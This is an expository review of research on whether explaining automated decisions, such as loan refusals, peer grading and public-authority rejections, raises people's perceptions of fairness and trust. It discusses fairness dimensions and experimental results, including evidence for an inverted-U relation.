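# Whether more explanation makes algorithmic decisions seem fairer

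## What perceived fairness is and what can be explained about a decision

Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a decision, or the process behind it, to be. It can differ from fairness as measured by an outside standard, such as a law or a statistical test. Computer scientists have devised many of these tests for algorithms. One of them, demographic parity, requires a lender's system to approve different groups, such as men and women, at the same rate. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system can pass this test and still seem unfair to the people it makes decisions about.

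Banks, employers and public agencies now use algorithms to make decisions about people, and those uneasy about this often call for explanations. The European Union's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In Illinois, a law in force since January 2020 requires more openness from employers who use AI to assess video interviews. Such rules can aim at transparency or at explanation. Transparency means making information about a system available, whether or not anyone understands it. A bank that published its computer code would be transparent, but most of its customers would not understand its decisions any better. An explanation is information that someone offers to help a person understand how or why a decision was made.

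### One refusal, six letters

In an invented example, Maria asks a bank for $12,000 to buy a car. She earns $2,900 a month, pays $640 a month on older debts, has held her job for eight months and paid one bill late last year. The bank's automated system turns her down, and the bank could write to her in any of these ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| None | We have declined your application. |
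| Factors | Our system considered your income ($2,900 a month), debt payments ($640 a month), time in your job (8 months), late payments (1) and the amount you asked for ($12,000). |
| Ranking of factors | These factors matter in the following order: debt payments, late payments, income, amount, time in job. |
| Counterfactual explanation | Our system would have approved the loan if your debt payments had been $450 a month or less, or if you had asked for $8,500 or less. |
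| Process information | A statistical model trained on our past loans estimates the chance that an applicant will stop repaying. The system declines anyone whose chance exceeds 8%. No employee reviews the result. |
| Justification | We use this model because it has predicted repayment better than our loan officers did. We count debt payments because borrowers who already owe a lot miss more instalments. |

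The letters with factors, a ranking and a counterfactual follow the pattern of an experiment on home loans by Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*. One applicant in their material earned $3,069 a month and wanted to borrow $71,000 over 480 months. The system refused him even though he had a good credit history, the factor ranked most important. The researchers computed the ranking for the model as a whole, so it shows what matters across applicants in general, and a reader can only guess why the system refused this one. The counterfactuals were more specific to his case. They showed that the system would have approved the loan with a co-applicant earning at least $800 a month, with a term of 408 months or less, or for a property in a rural area, but they did not explain why the cutoff was 408 months.

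Process information and justification come from research on hiring. Langer, Baum and colleagues separated the two in *Spare me the details* (2021) because job applicants in earlier studies had been given both at once. Process information explains how the system works, for example that software will analyse what you say in the interview and how you say it. A justification explains why it is right to use this system or this criterion, for example that the method predicts job performance. Maria could follow every step of the bank's process and still see no good reason for a cut-off at 8%. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar similarly distinguishes explaining an act by its causes from explaining it by the reasons for it.

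Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that the bare refusal does not explain anything. "The algorithm output a no" may be a reason why Maria has no loan, but only in the way that "because I said so" is a reason why a child gets no more candy. They count a reason as a practical explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question, helps the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. So no letter in the table is best for everyone. The counterfactual suits Maria if she means to apply again, but the list of factors may serve her better if she suspects the bank of discriminating.

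### The four dimensions of justice

"Was that fair?" is several questions in one, and psychologists who study organizations took from the 1960s to 2001 to pull them apart. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, traces the history. The earliest work dealt only with outcomes. Adams argued in 1965 that people compare what they get, relative to what they put in, with the same ratio for somebody else, and feel equitably treated when

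outcomes (self) / inputs (self) = outcomes (other) / inputs (other).

Later theorists added that equal shares can also seem fair when the goal is group harmony, as can shares according to need when the goal is personal welfare. Distributive fairness is how fair people judge the division of outcomes to be, by whichever norm fits the case.

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found in 1975 that parties to legal disputes judged the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict. The parties thought the procedure was fair when they had process control, meaning a chance to voice their concerns and so influence the result. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to algorithms, where process control might mean a say over which data the system uses. They also discuss outcome control, the ability to appeal or modify a decision after it is made.

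Gerald Leventhal widened the idea in 1980 with a list of criteria. A fair procedure is consistent, suppresses bias, relies on accurate information, allows for correction, meets ethical standards and reflects the concerns of the people it affects. Both lines of work are about procedural fairness, which is how fair people judge the way a decision is reached to be. Some of Leventhal's criteria are hard for Maria to check from any of the six letters. She can see which facts about her the bank used and whether they are accurate, but to judge consistency she would need to know how the system treated other people.

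In a 1986 study of recruitment, Robert Bies and Joseph Moag noticed that people also judge how those carrying out a procedure treat them. Greenberg later divided this judgement into interpersonal and informational fairness. Interpersonal fairness concerns respect and propriety. Informational fairness is the judgement that one received adequate information about a decision and adequate reasons for it. Colquitt built a questionnaire for all four dimensions in 2001, and in two independent samples a four-part structure fitted the answers better than one, two or three parts did.

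A person can rate one dimension of fairness high and another low. Suppose Maria gets a courteous refusal letter with a clear counterfactual, then hears that a colleague with the same pay and the same debts got the loan. She may rate the bank well on respect and information but badly on the outcome. Another customer, Tom, gets his loan with a one-line message and later finds out that the system scored his neighbourhood. He accepts the result but objects to the procedure. Experiments with algorithms have also found that people judge process and outcome separately. Fairness also differs from outcome favorability, which is whether the decision is good or bad for the person judging it. An applicant can hate a refusal and still think it fair. Colquitt cites hundreds of studies that distinguish the two.

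Still, the four ratings tend to rise and fall together. Studies with Colquitt's questionnaire typically find correlations in the .50s between distributive and procedural fairness and in the .60s between procedural and informational fairness. A correlation of .6 means that two ratings share 36% of their variance, which is substantial, but most of the variance in each is unshared. An experiment that finds a gain in informational fairness therefore does not show a gain in the other three.

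### What fairness ratings get confused with

Researchers often measure one thing and report it as another, but *There Is Not Enough Information* is clear about what it measured. Participants rated whether they had received enough information to judge the system, and the researchers say they did not ask whether the procedure or its outcome was fair. Their informational fairness scale, however, includes the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made," so a higher score may partly reflect people's belief that they understand the process better.

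People can think they understand a decision and be wrong. Lazar distinguishes the mere feeling of understanding from justified understanding, and holds that only the second is the aim of an explanation. Maria may feel certain that she was denied the loan because of her late bill, when the reason was her debts. A rating scale would measure her confidence, but to find the mistake, a researcher would have to ask her a question with a right answer.

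Trust is also related to perceived fairness but distinct from it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) has participants rate an algorithm's fairness, its objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it on four separate scales, and follows earlier work in treating trust as willingness to be subjected to a decision-maker. Maria, for example, can trust the model to predict repayment and still think it unfair that one late bill, paid in a month when she was ill, should count against her. Researchers disagree about which comes first. Schoeffer and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a product of informational fairness, while Lindermayr and colleagues assume that trust in a developer or institution shapes the fairness judgement. Both could be true, in which case a trust rating is a poor substitute for a fairness rating.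 Definitions of trust also vary. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2021 review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that researchers did not always include elements as basic as the vulnerability of the person who trusts.

Acceptance means going along with a decision or agreeing to use a system. People do this for many reasons; Maria might accept the refusal because arguing with a bank is tiring. In the framework of Lindermayr and colleagues, a fairness judgement contributes to acceptance but doesn't determine it, and acceptance may in time influence the judgement. Langer and colleagues made a similar distinction in hiring research, measuring how fair applicants found an automated interview separately from how attractive they found the employer.

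Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and should be obeyed. Maria may accept that a bank is entitled to choose its borrowers and still resent how it chose this time. Lazar instead uses "legitimacy" to mean a moral standard that power has to meet regardless of what people believe about it. He argues that those who govern owe explanations to the political community as a whole, so that its members can determine whether the power over them is legitimate, and this argument doesn't depend on explanations making anyone feel better.

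### Three sources of opacity

A process is opaque to Maria if she cannot see or follow how it works. In a widely used 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) summarises them as intentional opacity, which protects the intellectual property of an algorithm's inventors; illiterate opacity, which exists because most people lack the technical skills to understand algorithms; and intrinsic opacity, which comes from the nature of certain machine-learning methods.

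Explanation works best when the obstacle is a lack of technical knowledge. The bank can describe its process in plain words, as in the fifth letter, or an independent expert can advise Maria.

Explanation only partly overcomes the opacity of a complex model. Lazar describes models that weigh relations among so many variables that human analysts cannot take them in. Their behaviour also departs from the smooth patterns people expect, so a little more income might help one applicant and hurt another. No letter can make such a model intelligible as a whole, but the bank can rerun it with different figures and find that it would have approved a loan of $8,500. That is true and useful even if nobody at the bank can follow the calculation. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think people often overstate this kind of opacity, since an organisation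 can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, including the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices. An organisation can also use a simpler model, though it may be less accurate.

Secrecy is different because an explanation cannot remove it unless the organisation chooses to disclose what it knows, or a court or regulator orders it to. A bank can write Maria a clear and accurate letter without revealing any of its secrets. Organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that competitors would copy the system or that applicants would game it to win approvals they do not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg reply that these worries are sometimes real but are also useful excuses for hiding a careless or biased system. They propose starting with error rates for different groups, which an organisation can publish without giving away trade secrets or helping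 anyone to cheat. Large disparities would then create a presumption in favour of further disclosure.

### The claim under test

According to Langer and colleagues, researchers and practitioners usually agree that additional information can make people more accepting of a process, product or system, and work on explainable AI rests partly on the same expectation. Schoeffer and his co-authors hypothesized that perceptions of informational fairness increase with the amount of information given. To test this, they showed each group of participants everything the previous group had seen, plus some further information.

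Their hypothesis is modest. It concerns only one dimension of fairness, and an experiment that compares group averages can support it even if some participants would have thought better of the system had they known less. They also treat information as a single quantity, although a ranking of factors and a justification are different kinds of information. The everyday assumption behind many calls for explanation is stronger in every respect. It is that, for any decision and any person, adding information never lowers perceived fairness and usually raises it.

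## The view that more explanation makes decisions seem fairer

People who expect explanations to make decisions seem fairer usually start from the fact that outsiders see little of how decisions are made. Maria knows that the bank turned her down, but she can't tell whether it chose at random or counted her postcode against her. In *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) describe employees in much the same position. They seldom see how managers reach a decision, so the manager's explanation may be their main or only evidence of whether it was fair. Someone who gets a lower performance rating than expected, and hears no convincing reason for it, is likely to think it unfair.

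On this view, a reason shows Maria that the bank followed some rule rather than acting on a whim. It also lets her check the bank's work. If the bank writes that it counted two late payments and she has made only one, she can ask for a correction. And by answering her at all, the bank treats her as someone it owes an answer. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that researchers have credited explanations with two benefits, the information they contain and the respect they convey. An explanation with no information should make the decision seem no fairer if the benefit comes from information, but slightly fairer if it comes from respect.

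### Explanations from bosses and employers

Research on this question predates the worry about algorithms. In a 1987 study that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, Bies and Shapiro asked business students to judge several cases of questionable conduct by a manager. The half who also read an excuse for the conduct rated the manager as fairer than the other half did. In a follow-up, students recalled a time when their own boss had refused a request. Those who found the boss's explanation more adequate rated the boss as fairer and reported less anger. The follow-up is weaker evidence, because people who like their boss may approve of both the explanation and the refusal.

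Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled 54 samples. They found that explanations strongly affected fairness judgements and helped more when the news was bad. Excuses worked better than justifications. Someone giving an excuse concedes that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it ("head office froze the budget"), while someone giving a justification accepts responsibility and argues that the outcome serves a worthwhile end. None of the six letters to Maria contains an excuse, so the bank has not tried the kind of explanation that worked best.

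Hiring is the closest precedent for automated decisions, since employers have long used standardised tests whose purpose applicants may not see. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools 26 samples totalling 3,481 people. Explanations improved applicants' views of the fairness of the process and of the employer. They also raised applicants' motivation and, through it, their scores on cognitive ability tests.

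According to ScienceForWork's *Improving candidate experience for less than $1*, a summary for recruiters, the applicants in these studies learned why they had to take a test and how it related to the job. That is closer to a justification than to a list of factors, so the meta-analysis is better evidence for the last of Maria's letters than for the second. Explanations also increased perceived fairness more for personality tests than for ability tests. ScienceForWork suggests this is because most candidates can see the use of an ability test but are less sure what a personality test is for. If so, an explanation helps most when people doubt that the criterion is relevant to the decision.

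Not every study supports this view. In *The Effects of Legitimizing Explanations on Applicants' Perceptions of Fairness* (2003), 157 undergraduates took an ability test and a personality test after reading explanations of varying detail. A general explanation made the ability test seem fairer, but a specific one did not, and no explanation changed how fair the personality test seemed. The study was small, and the wider evidence is more favourable. In *Applicant Perspectives During Selection* (2017), McCarthy, Bauer and colleagues reviewed 145 studies published since 2000 and named explanations, feedback and the job relevance of a test as the features most consistently related to perceived fairness.

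### One refused loan, four amounts of information

Schoeffer and colleagues studied the question for automated decisions in 2022. They recruited 401 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the answers of the 397 who passed their attention checks. The participants were 25.7 years old on average, and almost half were students. Each read about two people whom a finance company had refused a home loan.

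The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first group learned only that the company had refused the loan and promptly informed the applicant electronically. The second group also saw the eleven factors that the system considered, with the applicant's details. The third group saw all of that and a ranking of the factors, and the fourth saw three counterfactuals as well. Everyone then rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Participants also answered an open question about what information was missing, and the last column of the table shows how many people named nothing.

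| Information shown | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Missed no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
| Factors | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| Factors and ranking | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| Factors, ranking and counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

Informational fairness rose by 0.97 points from the first group to the last, or about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. Trustworthiness rose by half a point, or about half a standard deviation. The list of factors alone made no significant difference to either rating. The ranking and the counterfactuals each significantly raised informational fairness. No single step significantly raised trustworthiness, although the ranking came close (p = 0.052). The list's effect is also hard to isolate, because only the three groups that saw factors read in the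 case description that an automated system had made the decision.

To find out how the gain in trust came about, the researchers fitted a path model. This is a set of linked regressions in which a number on each arrow gives the strength of one effect with the others held constant. The arrow from the amount of information to informational fairness has a coefficient of 0.37, and the arrow from informational fairness to trustworthiness has one of 0.78. The effect that runs through both is their product:

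0.37 × 0.78 ≈ 0.29.

A third arrow goes straight from the amount of information to trustworthiness, and its coefficient is −0.09. The total effect of information on trust is therefore

0.29 − 0.09 = 0.20.

The negative number means that, of two people who feel equally well informed, the one who saw more information trusts the system slightly less. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people understand the system but also revealed things that damaged their trust. The participants' comments support this. In 72% of the comments on unsuitable factors, participants called some factors irrelevant to a person's ability to repay a loan, and in 28% they objected on moral grounds, mostly to the use of gender, education and marital status. Some participants took the presence of gender on the list as a sign of bad intent. Many felt better about it when the ranking showed that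 gender mattered least.

The negative path could also be a statistical artefact. Someone who felt well informed after reading only that the company had refused the loan was probably a generous rater, and would tend to rate their trust in the system highly too. Someone who felt equally well informed after reading the factors, the ranking and the counterfactuals was not necessarily generous. Comparing these two people would produce a negative path even if the extra information had not reduced anyone's trust. The researchers randomly assigned the information but not the feeling of being informed, which they measured in the same questionnaire as trust, so general goodwill may also have inflated the 0.78. The total effect is more reliable because it compares randomly assigned groups.

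A more serious doubt about the main result is that the informational fairness scale measures whether people thought they had enough information, so a higher score from those who received more shows little more than that they noticed the extra text. It does show that the information seemed relevant to them, which padding would not have, and the weak result for the list of factors suggests that length alone was not enough. But people can feel fully informed about a procedure and still think it is deeply unfair.

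*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021), the same researchers' pilot, also measured procedural fairness. The average rating was 3.28 for people who saw factors, 3.40 with the ranking and 3.91 with counterfactuals, so the procedure seemed fairer to those who knew more. But with only 58 participants, the difference between the first and last groups was barely significant (p = 0.040), and it lost significance once the researchers controlled for gender. Understanding the explanation correlated at 0.69 with informational fairness but at only 0.23 with procedural fairness, which was too weak in so small a sample to show that people who understood the system better thought its procedure fairer.

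Answers to the open question in the main study suggest that the explanations were missing a justification for the factors, which no group received. Among people who saw only the factors, 23% wanted to know why the system used those factors and not others. Even in the group with the most information, 14% asked for reasons behind the choice or ranking of factors, and one participant wondered why a rural property should make approval easier.

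### Reasons from public authorities

Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), an experiment from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, avoids the measurement problem by asking people directly how fair a decision was. The 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each read about three people whose requests were refused by public bodies: an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lived; a mother who wanted a place in a bilingual daycare centre near her home; and a business psychology graduate who wanted to take a master's degree in psychology.

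About half of the participants read letters signed by an official named Meyer. The others read that the decision was fully automatic. The letters also gave different reasons for the decision, and a control group saw no reason. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The two ratings correlated at .88, so the researchers averaged them. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added compared with no reason, across all three cases.

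| Reason given | The daycare letter, in short | Gain, human decision | Gain, automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of regulations | We allocate places under the applicable regulations. | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the centres you choose. | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule and counterfactual | You could have had an offer if you had considered centres farther away. | 0.74 | 1.10 |
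| Rule and cause | The centres you chose have no free places. | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case raised fairness ratings most, and they raised them more for automated decisions than for human ones, which narrowed the gap between the two. When letters gave no such reason, people rated the automated decision more than 0.47 points below the human one. The gap was 0.21 points with a counterfactual and 0.17 with a cause. For the asylum seeker and the graduate, the remaining gap was too small to be statistically significant. In the daycare case, automated decisions still scored 0.26 to 0.36 points lower.

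One likely reason for the extra benefit is that people suspect software of ignoring their circumstances. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed studies in which people thought human decisions fairer, and found that the main reason was a belief that algorithms leave out context and anything hard to put into numbers. A sentence about the applicant's own case shows that the system considered at least some of their circumstances. An official's signature may already suggest that someone did so, in which case the sentence would add less.

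Mentioning regulations raised perceived fairness, even though every public body has to follow regulations and the phrase gave people nothing to check. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that explanations work by letting people check the criteria. The respect account predicts it, although the phrase may also have reassured people that some rule existed. Information clearly matters too, because reasons about the individual case added roughly two to four times as many points as the mention of regulations. But more information did not always help. When a human had decided, the general rule did no better than the mention of regulations, and in the university case it did worse. The admission rule was much longer than the other two, and Henning and Langenbach suspect that it overloaded readers. They cite René Kizilcec's 2016 finding that people can lose trust when an explanation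 gives too much information.

The gains were also limited. A human official's refusal scored about 3.2 out of 7 with no reason given, and the best letter raised this to about 4, the midpoint of the scale. The researchers acknowledge that these refusals were easy to explain, because each followed from one plain fact, such as a full daycare centre. When a model weighs hundreds of variables, there may be no such fact to report. Even so, authorities often could give a simple reason but are not required to. German administrative law requires reasons for many official decisions but exempts some automated ones, even though giving reasons helped most with automated decisions in this experiment.

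An authority could also publish its algorithm and leave people to look for the reasons themselves. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared this kind of access with explanation in two scenarios: a visa denial, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation increased trust more than access did, and part of the gain extended to the official who worked with the algorithm. However, the effects varied between the two scenarios.

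Fang and colleagues' 2025 replication of *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* had a mixed outcome, according to FORRT's online atlas of replications. They confirmed that explanation increases trust, but found that access to the algorithm also mattered. People may value access they never use, perhaps because it lets experts examine the algorithm. The case for explaining decisions is therefore stronger than the case that publishing the algorithm makes no difference.

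*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In the first experiment, with 717 people, some participants read about the procedure, some about the rationale for the recommendation and some about both. All three kinds of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that citizens may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. That would also account for the effect of the empty phrase in the German letters. It would mean that an authority could get much of the benefit without telling people anything they could use to find a mistake.

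### Pooled results on trust and fairness

The largest pool of evidence concerns trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, screened 1,305 search results and kept 90 studies with usable statistics. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variance in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results. "Weak" is correct by the scale they adopt, which applies that label to correlations from 0.1 to 0.3.

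The narrow confidence interval describes only the average. Results varied considerably between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Their estimated variance in true effects (0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095) implies that most settings would have a correlation between zero and almost 0.4. An organisation that adds explanations to its system might therefore see a fair-sized gain in trust or none at all, and it can't predict which from the average.

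There are also reasons to be cautious about the average. Atf and Lewis report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, which are an unusual source for a correlation coefficient. The studies also cover a wide range of topics, from data governance to dashboard design, and many concern people who use an AI system as a tool. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic program is in a different position from a patient the program has placed low on a waiting list.

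The evidence is divided on whether trust reliably rises and falls with perceived fairness, so findings about trust may not apply to fairness. Starke and colleagues cite several analyses by Shin in which perceived fairness increased trust in a recommendation, but also a 2021 study by Kasinidou and colleagues that found no correlation between the two. The German experiment is therefore stronger evidence for this view than many of the 90 trust studies, because its participants rated fairness.

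Studies of perceived fairness itself are fewer, and their results are less consistent. Starke and colleagues found 39 empirical studies of how fair people think algorithmic decisions are, with more than 25,000 observations, but only some of the studies dealt with explanation or transparency. Shin found in 2021 that explanations made a news recommendation system seem fairer. A 2018 study by A. J. Wang found that transparency increased perceived fairness, while Ruotong Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that different degrees of transparency had no significant effect. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, explanations raised or lowered perceived fairness, depending on what they showed about how the algorithm had divided things up.

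Some of this disagreement may come from measurement. Seven of the 39 studies relied on a single question, such as "how fair was this decision?", and sixteen adapted questionnaires that psychologists had written for decisions by humans. Starke and colleagues found no validated scale that measures several dimensions of fairness in decisions by algorithms. The gain in fairness that one study reports may therefore be only in the information dimension, while another study's null result may concern the outcome. The review also draws heavily on the United States, where 23 of the 39 studies were conducted.

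### Judging a stranger's refusal

Participants in the loan experiment and the German one rated decisions that did not affect them, about a man who wanted a $71,000 loan or a mother who needed daycare. Bobocel and Zdaniuk distinguish between people whom a decision affects and third parties who observe it, and note that most of the older workplace studies dealt with people who were affected. Much of the newer evidence on algorithms comes from observers.

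This could bias the results either way, but older research suggests that the experiments may understate the effect. Truxillo and colleagues found larger gains in perceived fairness in field settings than in laboratory studies, and Shaw, Wild and Colquitt found that explanations helped more after unfavourable outcomes. Someone who has just lost a job or a loan has more reason to want an explanation than someone taking a paid survey.

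But the person affected also has more reason to reject it. Two studies in the review by Starke and colleagues found that people think an algorithm is fairer when it decides in their favour. Maria also knows things that an onlooker does not. If the bank cites her late payment, an onlooker will probably find that sensible, but Maria remembers that she was in hospital that week. A brief, plausible reason may therefore satisfy an onlooker more easily than it satisfies her.

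The German data offer slight evidence of both tendencies. Parents rated the daycare refusal as less fair than people without children did, presumably because they could imagine receiving it. But in all three cases, people who had been through the procedure, or were close to someone who had, rated the refusals as fairer. Henning and Langenbach do not report whether giving reasons had less effect on parents than on everyone else, the comparison that would be closest to Maria's situation.

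## The view that there is a right amount of information

Some researchers think perceived fairness and trust rise as people go from no information to some, then fall as the information piles up, so that a graph of either would look like an upside-down U. They expect that if Maria's bank combined all of its explanations in one long letter, perhaps with a technical appendix, the letter would do worse than a single clear page.

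People who hold this view give two reasons why too much explanation makes a decision seem less fair. The first is that people can take in only so much at once, so a long or technical explanation may confuse them and erode their trust. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, derive this from cognitive load theory, which John Sweller proposed in 1988. The second is that an account of the procedure gives a disappointed person something to judge besides the result, but figures about their own case draw their attention back to the result, which then seems unfair again.

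Overload should increase with an explanation's length and difficulty, whatever its subject, and should reduce understanding. A single sentence about the bad result is enough to shift attention to it, and that shift should not bother people who got what they wanted. The counterfactual in Maria's letter is short and easy to follow, but it is entirely about the loan she didn't get.

### From a grading dispute to an experiment

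The best-known evidence for the curve is René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), which grew out of a dispute in a large university class. Each teaching assistant had marked all the homework for one group of students, and those with a strict marker noticed that their peers were getting higher grades. The students calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when the instructor released both the original and the adjusted grades.

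Kizilcec tested the three stages of this story (no explanation, an account of the procedure, and the procedure plus the data) in an online course where students graded one another's essays. He analysed 103 learners, who had also graded their own essays. Their course certificates depended on the grades, so they were judging a decision about themselves, unlike the onlookers in the loan and German experiments.

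He randomly assigned learners to three levels of transparency. The 39 with low transparency read one sentence: "Your computed grade is X, which is the grade you received from your peers." The 34 with medium transparency read that the system had adjusted their peers' grades for bias and accuracy, using an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades" to correct for easy and harsh graders. The 30 with high transparency read the same text and also saw the raw grades from their peers and how the system had adjusted them.

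On the same web page, learners rated how well they understood how their grade was calculated, how fair and how accurate the grading process was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four ratings into a trust index from 0 to 6 and does not report the fairness rating separately. He counted a learner's expectations as violated if they had scored their own essay more than two points higher than the system did.

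| Transparency | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, grade about as expected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

Among the disappointed learners, trust rose and then fell as transparency increased. Across all 103 learners, transparency had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.42), but it interacted significantly with disappointment (p = 0.035). The gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners was about one standard deviation with low or high transparency and disappeared with medium transparency.

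Kizilcec thinks people who get the grade they expected have little reason to study an explanation, while people who get a lower one read it closely for something that would justify the difference, which an account of a fair procedure can provide. He is less sure why the extra detail undid the benefit, and proposes both overload and a shift of attention. Learners rated their understanding higher with medium transparency than with high, which suggests overload, but he adds that people may blame a bad grade on not understanding the system in order to protect their self-image. The medium text was also difficult. Disappointed learners trusted the system most after reading it, even though it referred to an expectation maximization algorithm, and few people know what that is.

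### How much 103 learners can support

Kizilcec calls his result "initial evidence" for a bell-shaped relation and names the small sample as a limitation. Splitting the groups by expectation made them even smaller. He does not give their sizes, but his test statistics imply about 21 disappointed learners with low transparency and about 14 with high transparency. A few angry people can change the average a lot in groups that small.

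He also tested the gap at each level of transparency, but not the rise or fall between levels. A rough calculation from his means and standard deviations, assuming about half of the medium group was disappointed, suggests that the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 was not quite significant (p ≈ 0.07) and the fall to 2.77 was barely significant (p ≈ 0.03).

Disappointed learners had 0.70 points more trust with medium transparency than with low, while satisfied learners had 0.48 points less, which accounts for about two-fifths of the change in the gap between the groups. The drop among satisfied learners may be due to chance. If it is real, the explanation reduced trust in the system among people who had no complaint. According to Kizilcec, most learners on such courses assume that their grade is a simple average of the grades their peers gave them, so some may have learned only from the explanation that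 an algorithm had altered it.

Another weakness is that Kizilcec could randomly assign explanations but could not randomly choose which learners would be disappointed by their grades. Learners who got lower grades than they expected had rated their own essays more highly than their peers did. They may have been more confident or worse at writing, and either could affect how they judged a grading system.

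The biggest problem is that the high condition changed the kind of information as well as the amount. The medium text described the process and justified it slightly, by presenting the adjustment as a correction for bias. The high condition added results, in the form of raw grades. Suppose a learner gives her essay 12 points, her peers give it 12, 11 and 4, and the system arrives at 9. She would learn from the medium text that the system corrects for harsh graders, but the raw grades would show her that somebody gave her a 4 and that the correction did little about it. She could well conclude that the grade is unfair, however short and clear the page was. The experiment therefore can't show whether a longer account of the procedure would have done any harm, or whether the raw grades would have done the same harm on their own.

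Facts about the individual case do not always backfire. In the German experiment by Henning and Langenbach, these facts raised fairness ratings more than any other reasons did. In the loan experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, informational fairness rose steadily up to the fullest explanation. But participants in both experiments had no disappointment of their own for the facts to remind them of.

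### A larger search for the curve

Esch and colleagues looked for the curve in a much larger sample, analysing data from 929 people who were roughly representative of the German population in age, gender and education. Each took part in four trials of an AI system that allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and waited while 40 other people supposedly did the same. They got what they wanted in two trials, chosen at random, and something else in the other two.

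A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw a balanced explanation, which consisted of a short list of the factors and a statement that the system had weighed them against the places available. The rest saw a description of the optimisation algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences. Esch and colleagues predicted that the balanced explanation would do best, especially after bad news.

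Kizilcec's pattern did not reappear. The study assessed each effect with a Bayes factor, which compares how well a statistical model predicts the data with the effect and without it. A factor of 10 favours the effect by ten to one, and a factor of 0.1 favours its absence by the same margin. The factor for transparency was 0.003 or lower for every rating. The factor for the interaction between transparency and outcome, where the pattern would have shown up, was 0.013 or lower.

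Outcome favorability, by contrast, had large effects.

| Rating | Scale | Gain from a favourable outcome | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | 1 to 5 | 1.44 | 1.36 to 1.52 |
| Procedural fairness | 1 to 5 | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Acceptance | 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| Intention to use the system | 1 to 7 | 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.96 |

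People who got the garden plot they wanted understandably thought the allocation fairer than those who didn't. They also rated the procedure 0.83 points fairer, although it was the same for both groups.

The Bayes factors for transparency call for some caution because they depend on how large an effect the researchers treated as plausible in advance. If that range is very wide, a small real effect can produce a Bayes factor that favors no effect. Esch and colleagues used their software's default settings and do not report the effect of transparency in scale points. Still, with about 310 people per explanation, each rating four decisions, they should have detected a fall about as large as the one Kizilcec found, which was almost a full point.

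Participants also rated how human or mechanical each task was on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ratings varied widely. Those who rated a task one standard deviation (a little under 30 points) more mechanical rated the procedure 0.09 points fairer and the result 0.11 points fairer. The effect on the perceived fairness of the result was stronger when people did not get what they wanted, while the effects on acceptance and intention to use were stronger when they did.

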